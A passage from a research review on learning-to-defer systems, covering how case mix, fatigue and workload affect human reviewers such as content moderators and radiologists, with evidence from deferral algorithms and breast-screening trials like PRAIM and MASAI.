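Experience may also affect how people respond to a change in prevalence. Zhang, Hung and colleagues, in *Hip fracture or not?*, gave medical practitioners 50 X-rays, of which either 10 or 40 showed fractures. Changing the prevalence moved the criterion in opposite directions for specialists and for doctors who don't normally diagnose hip fractures. So a site can't assume its experienced moderators will make the same errors as people who have just learned to classify galaxies.

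### Should the site tell people the mix?

*Too Much of the Same* proposes warning people that the mix of deferred cases may be unbalanced, but does not test this. Other experiments suggest such a warning could replace one kind of error with another.

A general warning may do little. Levari and colleagues told some participants that blue dots would "definitely decrease", and paid others to keep their standard constant, but people in both groups still called more dots blue. Exact figures have a stronger effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for blasts, abnormal blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. The students knew the proportion of blasts in each set and got no feedback. When blasts made up 10% of a set, the students missed 51.1% of them. A majority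 vote missed slightly more, because most students misjudged a typical blast.

Suppose 20 of the moderator's 200 deferred comments are abusive. She would miss about ten of them if she behaved like those students. If she behaved like the participants with mostly smooth galaxies, she would miss about three but remove roughly 68 harmless comments. These figures come from different tasks, so they only illustrate the trade-off. The right choice depends on which error is worse for the site.

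Someone who knew the mix could score 90% on the mostly smooth queue by calling every galaxy smooth. A site that tells its moderators the mix should therefore count missed abuse and wrongful removals separately.

### Adding known cases

A site can also mix in comments whose correct answers it already knows and give feedback on those. This has more experimental support. Epping and colleagues tested it on a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Blast cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images and either 20% or 50% of the known images, which came with feedback. People missed fewer blast cells in the unlabelled images when the share in the known images was 50%.

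Earlier laboratory work had similar results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, including making people search more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only short bursts of searches with feedback and many targets helped people find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also caused more false alarms. In Wolfe's skin-lesion study, the effect of a set of images with feedback carried over to the next set, and the time between the two sets made no significant difference. A site might therefore be able to give moderators a practice session before their shift instead of interrupting their work.

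*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting extra test cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people read each mammogram.

All of these experiments tested ways to reduce misses of the rare class. Nobody has tested whether known cases would fix the opposite error in a deferred queue. A moderator who removes too many harmless comments might need feedback on a realistic mix, while one who misses abuse might need feedback on a balanced one. The site would have to find out which error a moderator makes before choosing the mix.

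### Balancing the queue itself

Adding ordinary comments without feedback could also make the queue more balanced, and the audit sample described earlier would do this in some cases. If 180 of the 200 deferred comments are abusive, adding 100 automatically decided comments, five of them abusive, lowers the abusive share from 90% to about 62%. But if only 20 of the deferred comments are abusive, the same sample lowers the share from 10% to about 8%, which makes the queue slightly less balanced.

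The galaxy results allow a rough estimate of the benefit of full balance. Balancing the mostly smooth queue would require 120 more non-smooth galaxies. If people then had the balanced group's accuracy, they would get about 13 or 14 more of the smooth galaxies right and about one fewer of the original non-smooth ones, a net gain of about 12 correct answers. With each review counted as 0.05 of an error, as earlier (c = 0.05), the 120 extra reviews would equal six errors, so balancing might be worthwhile. But the true class of a deferred case is unknown in advance, so the site could balance the queue only by the model's predictions, which are unreliable for precisely these cases.

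It may be better to address the cause by collecting more training examples of the class that has become common among deferred cases. Before the researchers removed training examples, the affected class made up about half of the deferred galaxies and tweets, so adding examples could make the queue more balanced and the model more accurate. This would help less with a class that is rare everywhere, because examples are hard to find. *Too Much of the Same* also proposes deferral methods that predict how the mix will affect people's accuracy instead of assuming that it is fixed.

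### Correcting answers afterwards

Another option is to leave the queue unchanged and adjust people's answers. Epping and colleagues asked some participants for the probability that a cell was a blast instead of a yes-or-no answer, then corrected these probabilities using images whose correct labels were known. Similarly, if half of the already-labeled comments that a moderator rates as 30% likely to be abusive are abusive, the site can treat her 30% as 50%.

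The correction assumes a straight-line relationship between stated and true probabilities on the log-odds scale:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Two numbers are estimated from the known cases: a, which moves all the probabilities up or down, and b, which makes them more or less extreme. Correcting the combined judgments of several people substantially improved their accuracy and calibration.

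This works for errors that come mainly from a shifted criterion, as in the galaxy study, because people's answers still contain useful information. It can't catch a threat that a moderator never noticed. The site would also need to update the correction whenever the mix changed. Moderators might take longer to give a probability for every comment than to choose "keep" or "remove".

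## Do volume, fatigue and time on the job change the result?

The people who classified galaxies were about as accurate at the end of 150 images as at the start. But a moderator works whole shifts, perhaps for years. She may get tired during a shift, improve with practice, or lose skills she doesn't need for the comments deferred to her. Any of these changes would violate the assumption that the person's performance stays the same, and several deferral methods now allow for some of them.

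### Why a short queue can still be tiring

A deferral policy mostly takes away the easy comments. Suppose the moderator needs 5 seconds for an easy comment and 30 seconds for a hard one. If 800 of the 1,000 comments are easy, the full queue takes her

(800 × 5) + (200 × 30) = 10,000 seconds

or about 2 hours 47 minutes. The 200 hard comments alone take 1 hour 40 minutes, so the model decides 80% of the comments but saves her only 40% of her time. If the site fills the saved time with more deferred comments, she will read about 333 hard comments in a row. Before, she read 200 in the same time, with easy ones in between.

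Easy comments might give a moderator a rest or might bore her, so it isn't clear whether a queue that includes them is more tiring than one that doesn't. Mou and colleagues note that fatigue may depend on the difficulty of the cases, but their simulations leave difficulty out. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* treats every deferred case as equally tiring and acknowledges that this is a simplification.

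### How much people decline in ordinary work

There is better evidence that people get worse during ordinary work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Another study they cite compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the versions that senior staff approved. The similarity between drafts and final versions fell over the working day, with a partial recovery around midday that was smaller towards the end of the week. Similar wording is only an indirect sign of a correct diagnosis.

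Large declines seem to be rare in short, easy sessions. Mou and colleagues examined 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 small images, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. Only 18 of them (0.7%), including the nine mentioned earlier, became less accurate by more than ten percentage points during the session. A few of the 18 were close to guessing for most of the session, so they had probably never been trying.

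People can also become more accurate as they work. One of the 18 improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, and then declined. A site that measures a new moderator's accuracy in her first week might therefore defer too little to her later.

### Limiting how many cases each person gets

The simplest way to allow for human limits is to cap each person's workload. Without a cap, the best deferral policy sends the whole queue to one moderator if she is better than the model and all her colleagues on every comment.

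Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, limit the number of cases each expert can receive in a batch, such as a day's work. They set limits by batch because a workload that is reasonable over a month could be impossible on a particular day. One model estimates the probability of each answer, and another estimates each expert's chance of being right. The second model can be trained on past cases that were each decided by only one expert, which is often all the data an organisation has. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once to maximise the expected number of correct decisions within the limits.

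To see why it helps to assign cases together, suppose two comments are waiting and two moderators have time for one each.

| Comment | Moderator A's chance of being right | Moderator B's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrel in slang | 90% | 85% |
| Veiled threat | 95% | 60% |

A system that assigns comments one at a time gives the quarrel to A, who is slightly better at it, and then has to give the threat to B, for an expected 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50 correct decisions. Giving the threat to A and the quarrel to B raises this to 0.95 + 0.85 = 1.80.

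Alves and colleagues tested their method, which assigns cases together, on synthetic bank account applications. Nine simulated fraud analysts and a model each took a share of the suspicious cases. A missed fraud counted as 1 and a false alarm as less. Across six combinations of alert rates and error weights, the method reduced weighted errors by an average of 8.4%. In one combination, weighted errors totaled 3.40 per 100 cases, compared with 3.63 for an earlier method that assigned cases one at a time, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the model alone. The earlier method also estimated each analyst's accuracy separately, so assigning cases together may not explain the whole difference. In another combination, the new method was no better than random assignment.

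A cap limits how much work people get, but the method still assumes that an analyst is as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first. Alves and colleagues also warn that the system might send the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall. They suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, to compare analysts fairly and to collect data for retraining.

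They also object to joint training, which lets the model specialise in the cases it keeps. Such a model will perform worst on the cases it normally defers, and it may have to decide those cases when staff are away. The same objection applies to any policy that lets the model take over from a tired person.

### Counting the queue and the wait

A cap doesn't account for how long a case waits. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a site where the rate of incoming posts and the number of reviewers both vary. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts per reviewer a month.

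In their system, the model makes a provisional decision to keep or remove each post as soon as it arrives. It can also put the post in a queue for review, but the provisional decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post. A wrong decision therefore does more harm the longer the post waits. Sending a post for review also delays the posts behind it.

Their policy weighs these two effects against each other. It sends a post for review if

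weight × expected harm per hour × hours the post stays active ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

The expected harm is the average harm from the model's provisional decision, and the weight sets how much that harm matters compared with delay. Suppose a wrong decision does one unit of harm per hour, posts stay active for 50 hours and the weight is 0.5. If the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about a post, the left side is 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 10, so the system sends the post for review unless more than ten similar posts are waiting. If the chance is 10%, the left side is 2.5, so the system doesn't send the post if three or more similar posts are waiting.

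With a fixed confidence threshold, the queue of cases for human review grows too long in busy hours, and reviewers run out of useful work in quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng simulated 500,000 time periods in which the number of reviewers repeatedly fell from nine to two. Their policy, which takes the queue into account, performed close to a benchmark that was given the reviewers' capacity in each period. Policies that did not consider the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the average arrival rate and the number of reviewers.

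### Learning only from reviewed posts

Human review is also the only way the system learns which posts are harmful. If it never sends a certain kind of post for review, it can't detect its mistakes on that kind. Lykouris and Weng built a simulation to show this. Posts of one kind had a 50% chance of being harmful and stayed active for a long time. Posts of another kind had a 95% chance of being harmful but stayed active for only a tenth as long.

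The first attempt used a common approach, in which the system generously estimates how useful a review would be when it has little data. The long-lived posts filled the queue and reviewers never saw the other kind, so the system never learned that the other kind was almost always harmful. The solution was to reserve one place in the queue for a post whose label would teach the system something, and to review that post first. The system then soon learned the difference between the two kinds.

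The audits described earlier also provide labels for posts that the system would not otherwise send to anyone. Lykouris and Weng point out that a separate team of labellers can waste reviewers' time in busy periods, whereas their system collects labels within the ordinary queue.

Dang and colleagues address the same problem with several experts. Their system gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was right, so when it defers to one moderator, it can't tell whether the model or another moderator would have done better. It therefore picks an option at random some of the time. This reduces accuracy, but without it the system might never detect that a moderator it stopped using has improved.

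Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so a long queue in their model can delay correct decisions without making reviewers less accurate. They leave imperfect reviewers to future work.

### When each deferred case makes the person more tired

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* removes this assumption. Its method, FALCON, treats a person's accuracy as a function of n, the number of cases they have already decided in the session. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up:

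accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / n at the peak)²

After the peak, it falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

Here m is the midpoint of the decline and k determines how steep it is. Suppose the peak is 90%, the floor 45%, k is 0.08 and m is 75. The person is then about 67% accurate after 75 cases and 50% accurate after 100. These values are within the ranges the researchers used for a set of images with 100 classes, on which their model alone was 65% accurate. With this curve, the person becomes less accurate than the model after about 78 cases.

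Only the cases a person decides tire them, and they don't recover until the next session. Deferring a case to the person can therefore improve that decision and still be a mistake, because it makes the person slightly worse at all their later decisions in the session. Standard learning to defer ignores this effect because it compares the person and the model on one case at a time.

FALCON instead looks for the policy that

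- gives the highest expected number of correct decisions over a whole session
- keeps the share of deferred cases within a chosen range, such as 55% to 65% for a coverage of about 40%.

The researchers train this policy by reinforcement learning. The policy tries out assignments in many simulated sessions and receives a reward for each correct decision. It can base each assignment on both the image and the number of cases the person has already decided. If it defers too many cases, training increases a penalty on deferral. If it defers too few, another penalty leads it to defer more.

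FALCON beat the best of four existing methods on all four datasets tested: everyday images, slides of colon tissue, photographs that express emotions and microscope images of mouse bone. The gains ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 points in the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is roughly a method's average accuracy over all coverage levels from 0% to 100%. The table shows how the gain on everyday images varied with how quickly the simulated person tired, when every method had trained on the same pattern of fatigue.

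| Simulated person | Best existing method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Tires at a normal rate | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases | 67.4 | 72.4 |

FALCON helped most when the simulated person tired quickly. When the person stayed accurate, dividing the images was no better than giving them all to a single decision-maker. This may be partly because the simulated person's mistakes were random, so no image suited that person better than another. A real moderator could be much better than the model at recognizing veiled threats, even if she never got tired.

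In the same study, adding a memory of the session to an ordinary deferral method, without training it to plan ahead, improved its results when it deferred few cases but worsened them when it deferred many. Tracking a person's fatigue may therefore not be enough if the system doesn't also account for how its next deferrals will affect them.

### A moderator who gets tired

In the comment example, the moderator gets 160 of her 200 deferred comments right, or 80%, while the model would get 65% right, so deferral is worthwhile on average. Suppose, though, that her accuracy is 90% on the first 100 comments she reads, 84% on the next 50 and 56% on the last 50. She still gets 90 + 42 + 28 = 160 right, but the model would do better than her on the last 50, so the best policy changes at that point.

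If the model decides the last 50 comments, it gets 32.5 right on average, compared with her 28. If each review counts as 0.05 errors, as before, the site should stop deferring sooner, once her accuracy falls below 65% + 5% = 70%.

A policy that plans ahead can do better still. Suppose the model would get 70% right on 150 of the deferred comments and 50% right on the other 50, which still averages 65%. The site could let the model decide 50 of the comments it is better at, spread through the day, instead of waiting until the moderator is tired. She would then read only 150 comments, including all 50 on which the model is least accurate.

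| Arrangement | Expected correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The moderator decides all 200 | 160 |
| The model decides the last 50 | 164.5 |
| The model decides 50 of its better comments, spread through the day | 167 |
| The moderator decides all 200, with a break that restores her to 84% for the last 50 | 174 |

The break gives the best result in this example because the moderator is much better than the model when she isn't tired. This benefit can't appear in FALCON, because its simulated person never recovers during a session. A site should consider breaks and shorter shifts before it moves comments from a tired moderator to a weaker model.

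The gains are also modest for the site as a whole. Going from 160 to 167 correct decisions raises team accuracy over all 1,000 comments by 0.7 percentage points.

### Following accuracy as it changes

The plan to save the moderator's effort assumes that each comment she reads tires her. If she gets tired only because it is late in the day, giving her fewer comments in the morning would not help in the afternoon. Mou and colleagues make this second assumption in their experiments, where a person's accuracy depends on a case's position in the sequence, regardless of how many earlier cases the system deferred.

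Their method therefore doesn't need to plan ahead. It uses the basic deferral rule without a cost per review, except that the person's chance of being right can change over time. Mou and colleagues point out that tracking these changes helps only if the person is sometimes better and sometimes worse than the model on the same kind of case. If a tired moderator is still better than the model, the best decision is still to defer.

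The system learns with Mozannar and Sontag's loss, but its score for "defer" can change over time. One version learns a separate score for each position in the sequence. Another uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the person was right on the last deferred case with a known result.

The table compares the recurrent version with a standard policy that ignores time. The image tests used the accuracy curves of three of the 18 people whose accuracy had dropped sharply, and the tweet tests used curves the researchers invented.

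| Task | How the person's accuracy changes | Standard policy | Drift-aware policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | Sharp drop late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Everyday images | Temporary lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Everyday images | Improvement, then gradual decline | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Abusive tweets | Steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Abusive tweets | Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
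| Abusive tweets | Improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

Mou and colleagues also simulated radiologists reading chest X-rays over a working week, using the pattern from the study of draft reports. They measured how well the system ranked X-rays with a condition above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.79 to 0.84 for one simulated group and from 0.77 to 0.81 for the other.

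But they had to exaggerate the radiologists' decline to get this result. They first scaled the pattern to accuracies between 69.5% and 88.5%, a range taken from real radiologists. At that scale, the changes were too small to affect which X-rays the system should defer as the week went on. They then amplified the changes until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, which they describe as a stress test. For radiologists whose accuracy varies only as much as the real ones' did, a fixed policy might have done just as well.

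The image results come closest to a test with real people, because Mou and colleagues replayed the three labellers' actual answers as well as simulating the labellers. The drift-aware policy beat the standard one by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest gain was not statistically significant.

However, the system had learned each person's accuracy curve from the same 200 answers that the researchers later replayed, so the curve already reflected roughly when that person would get worse. A real site would have to predict this from earlier sessions, and a moderator who lapses after 100 comments on Monday may not lapse at the same point on Tuesday.

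The system relied heavily on this advance knowledge. Hiding all feedback about whether the person was right reduced its performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the person behaved unexpectedly, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points during a temporary drop in accuracy. In another test, the researchers extended the sessions beyond the length used in training. When the person with the gradual decline was ten points less accurate than at the end of the original session, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than the standard policy.

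### Which parts are simulated

None of these methods has been tested in a trial with people working under it. The table shows the source of the human behaviour in each set of tests.

| Work | Source of the human decisions | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Alves and colleagues | Nine simulated analysts | How many cases each analyst can take |
| Lykouris and Weng | Simulated reviewers who never err | The number of reviewers and the length of the queue |
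| *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* | Simulated people | Accuracy, with each deferred case |
| Mou and colleagues | Simulated people, plus replayed answers from three labellers | Accuracy, with time |

The people in the FALCON paper's section on real-world human studies are also simulated. The paper gives simulated people judging slides of colon tissue a decline similar to one measured in a 1997 study of mammogram reading, where the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON beat the other methods in this test, which makes its fatigue curve more plausible. But the radiologists in the 1997 study were not reading cases that a model had selected.

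There is measured evidence that some people get worse during long sessions, and simulated evidence that a policy can use this when the pattern is known. No one has proved that deferred cases tire people faster than ordinary ones, or that a real team would do better with a policy that adapts to fatigue. People might also react to the policy. A moderator who notices that she gets fewer comments to review when she does badly could feel relieved or stop trying.

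A useful first experiment would compare the two assumptions about fatigue. Researchers could give two groups of moderators three-hour shifts, one with 100 deferred comments and the other with 200, and end both shifts with the same test comments. If fatigue comes from the number of comments, the group with 200 should do worse on the test. If it comes mainly from the length of the shift, the groups should do about equally well.

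### Responding to the operator's state

Policies that respond to the moderator's fatigue make deferral more like adaptive automation. FALCON's trigger is an estimate of workload, while the recurrent version of Mou and colleagues' method partly uses performance.

A performance trigger depends on whether the moderator's recent decisions were right, which a comment site usually doesn't find out quickly. The site could hide comments with known answers in her queue, but a short test is unreliable. Suppose the site gives her ten such comments and reduces her workload if she gets fewer than seven right. If her accuracy has dropped to 56%, she will still pass about 29% of the time. If it is still 84%, she will fail about 6% of the time. A longer test would be more reliable, but it would take more of her attention and detect a problem later.

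If the system stops sending comments to the moderator once the model has taken over, it gets no new evidence about her and can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to her to check.

They also warn that employers could use records of people's accuracy to monitor individual workers, and that people oversee less when the model takes over more cases. They recommend using the records only for deferral and letting experts override the system. An override would also be useful when the moderator knows something the system doesn't, for example that she has just had a break.

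### Skill over months and years

A limited search found no experiments on the skill or vigilance of people who saw only deferred cases for weeks or months. The nearest evidence is about people who use AI assistance, and it is disputed.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the best-known study, which followed experienced doctors performing colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced routine AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without AI, down from 28.4%. This would be a serious loss of skill if AI caused it, but the study included only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

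In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), hospital staff who worked with AI assistance said they had become worse at planning by hand and at checking quality. These personal accounts suggest what to look for, but they can't show how much skill people lost.

It is hard to know whether deferral would be better than assistance. With deferral, the moderator keeps practising on hard comments but rarely sees ordinary ones. With assistance, a doctor whose screen highlights every suspicious growth still sees every patient, but may get less practice at searching without help.

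*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that people are especially likely to lose skill if AI takes the routine work and leaves them only complex cases and system failures. It identifies junior staff as a particular concern, and proposes tracking their progress and giving them tasks just beyond what they can already do, even if an AI could do those tasks. To keep experts engaged, it suggests asking them to explain their judgments in detail. The paper doesn't measure whether these proposals work.

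On a comment site, a new moderator might start with comments the model could decide and move on to harder ones as she improves. A policy trained only to maximise accuracy would never assign her the easier comments, because reviewing them would take her time with little or no gain in accuracy. The site would have to treat those reviews as training time.

A direct test of skill would need to last for months. A site could randomly assign some moderators to deferred comments only and others to a mixture that includes ordinary comments, for the same total working time. Every month, both groups would judge a new set of comments drawn from the whole site, without help from the model. If the first group gradually fell behind on the ordinary comments, that would suggest lost skill. If both groups declined equally, the job itself would be a more likely cause than the deferral policy.

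## What has been found in hospitals and on moderation platforms?

Online experiments provide little evidence about long-term work under deferral, because most participants are new to the task, finish quickly and lose little by being wrong. Studies of breast screening can provide some of the missing evidence. The radiologists have years of practice, read thousands of mammograms a year and look for a disease that fewer than one in 100 of the women screened have. Their readings can also be checked against biopsies and later diagnoses.

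The weakest evidence comes from simulations on past records, which calculate how a division of cases would have turned out if radiologists' decisions had stayed the same. Two large studies provide stronger evidence because they followed radiologists working with an AI system, although only one assigned women at random.

### Simulations on past records

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulates a form of deferral called decision referral. An AI system scores how likely each mammogram is to show cancer. It classifies mammograms that score below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and defers the rest to a radiologist.

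The researchers set the thresholds on one group of German mammograms and tested them on 82,851 others, from two screening sites whose images had not been used to develop the AI.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI decides the confident cases, the radiologist the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist overall but more accurate on the mammograms where it was confident, so dividing the work between them gave better results than either alone. The AI correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms by itself. However, the data included only cancers that the screening programme had found, so the simulation can't show whether the AI would have caught cancers that both of the original radiologists missed.

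*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, which adds deferral to a diagnostic AI that a hospital can't retrain, for example because regulators approved it in a fixed form. The model and the deferral policy therefore can't be trained together. CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It uses these to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians do better at each score, and the hospital chooses how much a missed disease matters compared with a false alarm.

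Screening data contain few cancers, so many thresholds may fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets but helped at a US hospital where the training data included only 26 cancers.

The researchers also tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Ordinary double reading had caught 67.6% of the cancers and cleared 96.1% of the healthy women. When CoDoC deferred its uncertain cases to the same double reading, it caught 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, or about eight fewer needless recalls per 1,000 healthy women. Readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

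Dvijotham and colleagues also applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, but it improved only three of them. For the two most accurate systems, the researchers let the deferral policy learn from the test answers, which should have given it an unfair advantage. It still did hardly better than the AI alone, so no policy based on those systems' scores could have gained much from deferring to the radiologists.

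### Why past records fix the human decisions

When one of these simulations defers a mammogram, it uses the decision a radiologist made years earlier, while reading the full queue with no AI to take some of the work. The simulation therefore relies on the fixed-human premise, however it chooses which cases to defer.

CoDoC improved on the past decisions of every British reader, including readers whose decisions it had not learned from. This is good evidence that the policy can work with different radiologists, but it doesn't show that any of them would make the same decisions if they read only deferred mammograms. In the experiment on respiratory failure, a deferral notice seemed to make clinicians miss more treatments, an effect that a simulation on past decisions could not have revealed.

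The mix of cases could also change radiologists' decisions, through the prevalence effect. Leibig and colleagues note that cancer was about as common among the deferred mammograms as in the whole population, because the AI handled both clear cancers and clear normals. In practice, however, they intend radiologists to read the suspicious mammograms too. Suppose that six of 1,000 women have cancer, and that the AI clears 630 of the normal mammograms and wrongly clears 3% of the cancers. The radiologists' queue would then contain about 16 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Radiologists might catch more cancers than expected from their old decisions, but also recall more healthy women.

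Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept everything the AI was confident about. They say this assumption let them avoid guessing how people and the AI would interact, and that only a study of radiologists using the system could measure how it affects their decisions. Dvijotham and colleagues likewise call for studies with people who read medical images professionally.

A more recent Dutch simulation, described by the Radiological Society of North America in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), has the same limitation. The AI decided 38% of mammograms, including some recalls, and two radiologists read the rest. This division would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading.

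*Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, by Allegretto, reports that radiologists had also made more mistakes on the deferred mammograms, which were the ones the AI was uncertain about, according to the lead researcher, Sarah Verboom. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people found the deferred images easier than average.

### Decision referral in German clinics

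German radiologists later used a system based on decision referral in their daily work. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. This study, called PRAIM, did not automate any decisions. The AI tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal, but two radiologists still read every one. If a radiologist using the AI dismissed a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the system showed an alert that marked the region and prompted the radiologist to look again.

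After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI, and 5.7 when neither did. Radiologists recalled about the same share of women in both groups. But they chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI, so the adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups.

Real behaviour can be far from the simulation's assumption. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

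PRAIM also provides rare evidence on how radiologists handle easy cases and how they handle harder ones. The AI scored every mammogram, including those that radiologists read without seeing its results, so readers with and without AI can be compared on mammograms that the AI classified in the same way. The table makes this comparison using the study's unadjusted counts.

| | Read with AI | Read without AI |
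|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal: share sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Tagged normal: cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Not tagged normal: share sent to a consensus meeting | 23.0% | 17.6% |
| Not tagged normal: cancers found per 1,000 | 15.7 | 12.5 |

Among mammograms without a normal tag, radiologists with AI found a quarter more cancers than those without it. Even if the alerts account for all 204 cancers linked to them, the detection rate is still about 10% higher than without AI. Perhaps the radiologists examined these mammograms more carefully, or perhaps they became more willing to report something, since they also sent more of them to a consensus meeting, where several radiologists decide together.

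The difference could also come from who used the AI. The AI group recalled more women overall before adjustment (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), but slightly fewer after adjustment. An adjusted table might look quite different.

Radiologists using AI may have trusted the "normal" tag and read those mammograms too quickly. They found cancers in them about half as often as radiologists without AI, but the totals were only 20 and 25 cancers, so chance could explain much of the gap. They also sent just as many of these mammograms to a consensus meeting, which suggests that they weren't approving them automatically. But in more than half of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI, and the other may have been the one who flagged the mammogram.

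Radiologists using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram it tagged normal and 30 seconds on one it left unclassified. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times without the AI, so radiologists may have sped up on those tagged normal, slowed down on the others, or just read easy and hard images at their usual speeds.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group. The calculation again relies on the fixed-human premise.

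### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer ...*).

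Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading the image without them. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI was obviously wrong.

An earlier analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading ...*, covered the first 80,000 women. It reports how many cancers radiologists found at each risk level in the AI group.

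| Risk score | Readers | Mammograms | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 (one in about 5,000) |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 (one in 212) |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 (one in 14) |

Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was very unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was fairly likely. This relies on the prevalence effect, which could also lead radiologists to miss some of the rare cancers among low-risk mammograms.

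The final results, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), cover all the women and add the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
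|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so the trial met its main goal, but it didn't prove that AI-supported screening leaves fewer cancers undetected.

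Screening can find cancers that would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not always a benefit. The results from Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and the number of lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue did not increase.

### Fewer second readings, but no automated cases

In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the AI's coverage (the share of cases it decides alone) was zero. The trial tested whether a hospital can safely move radiologists' attention from low-risk to high-risk mammograms, not whether it can leave the low-risk ones to the AI.

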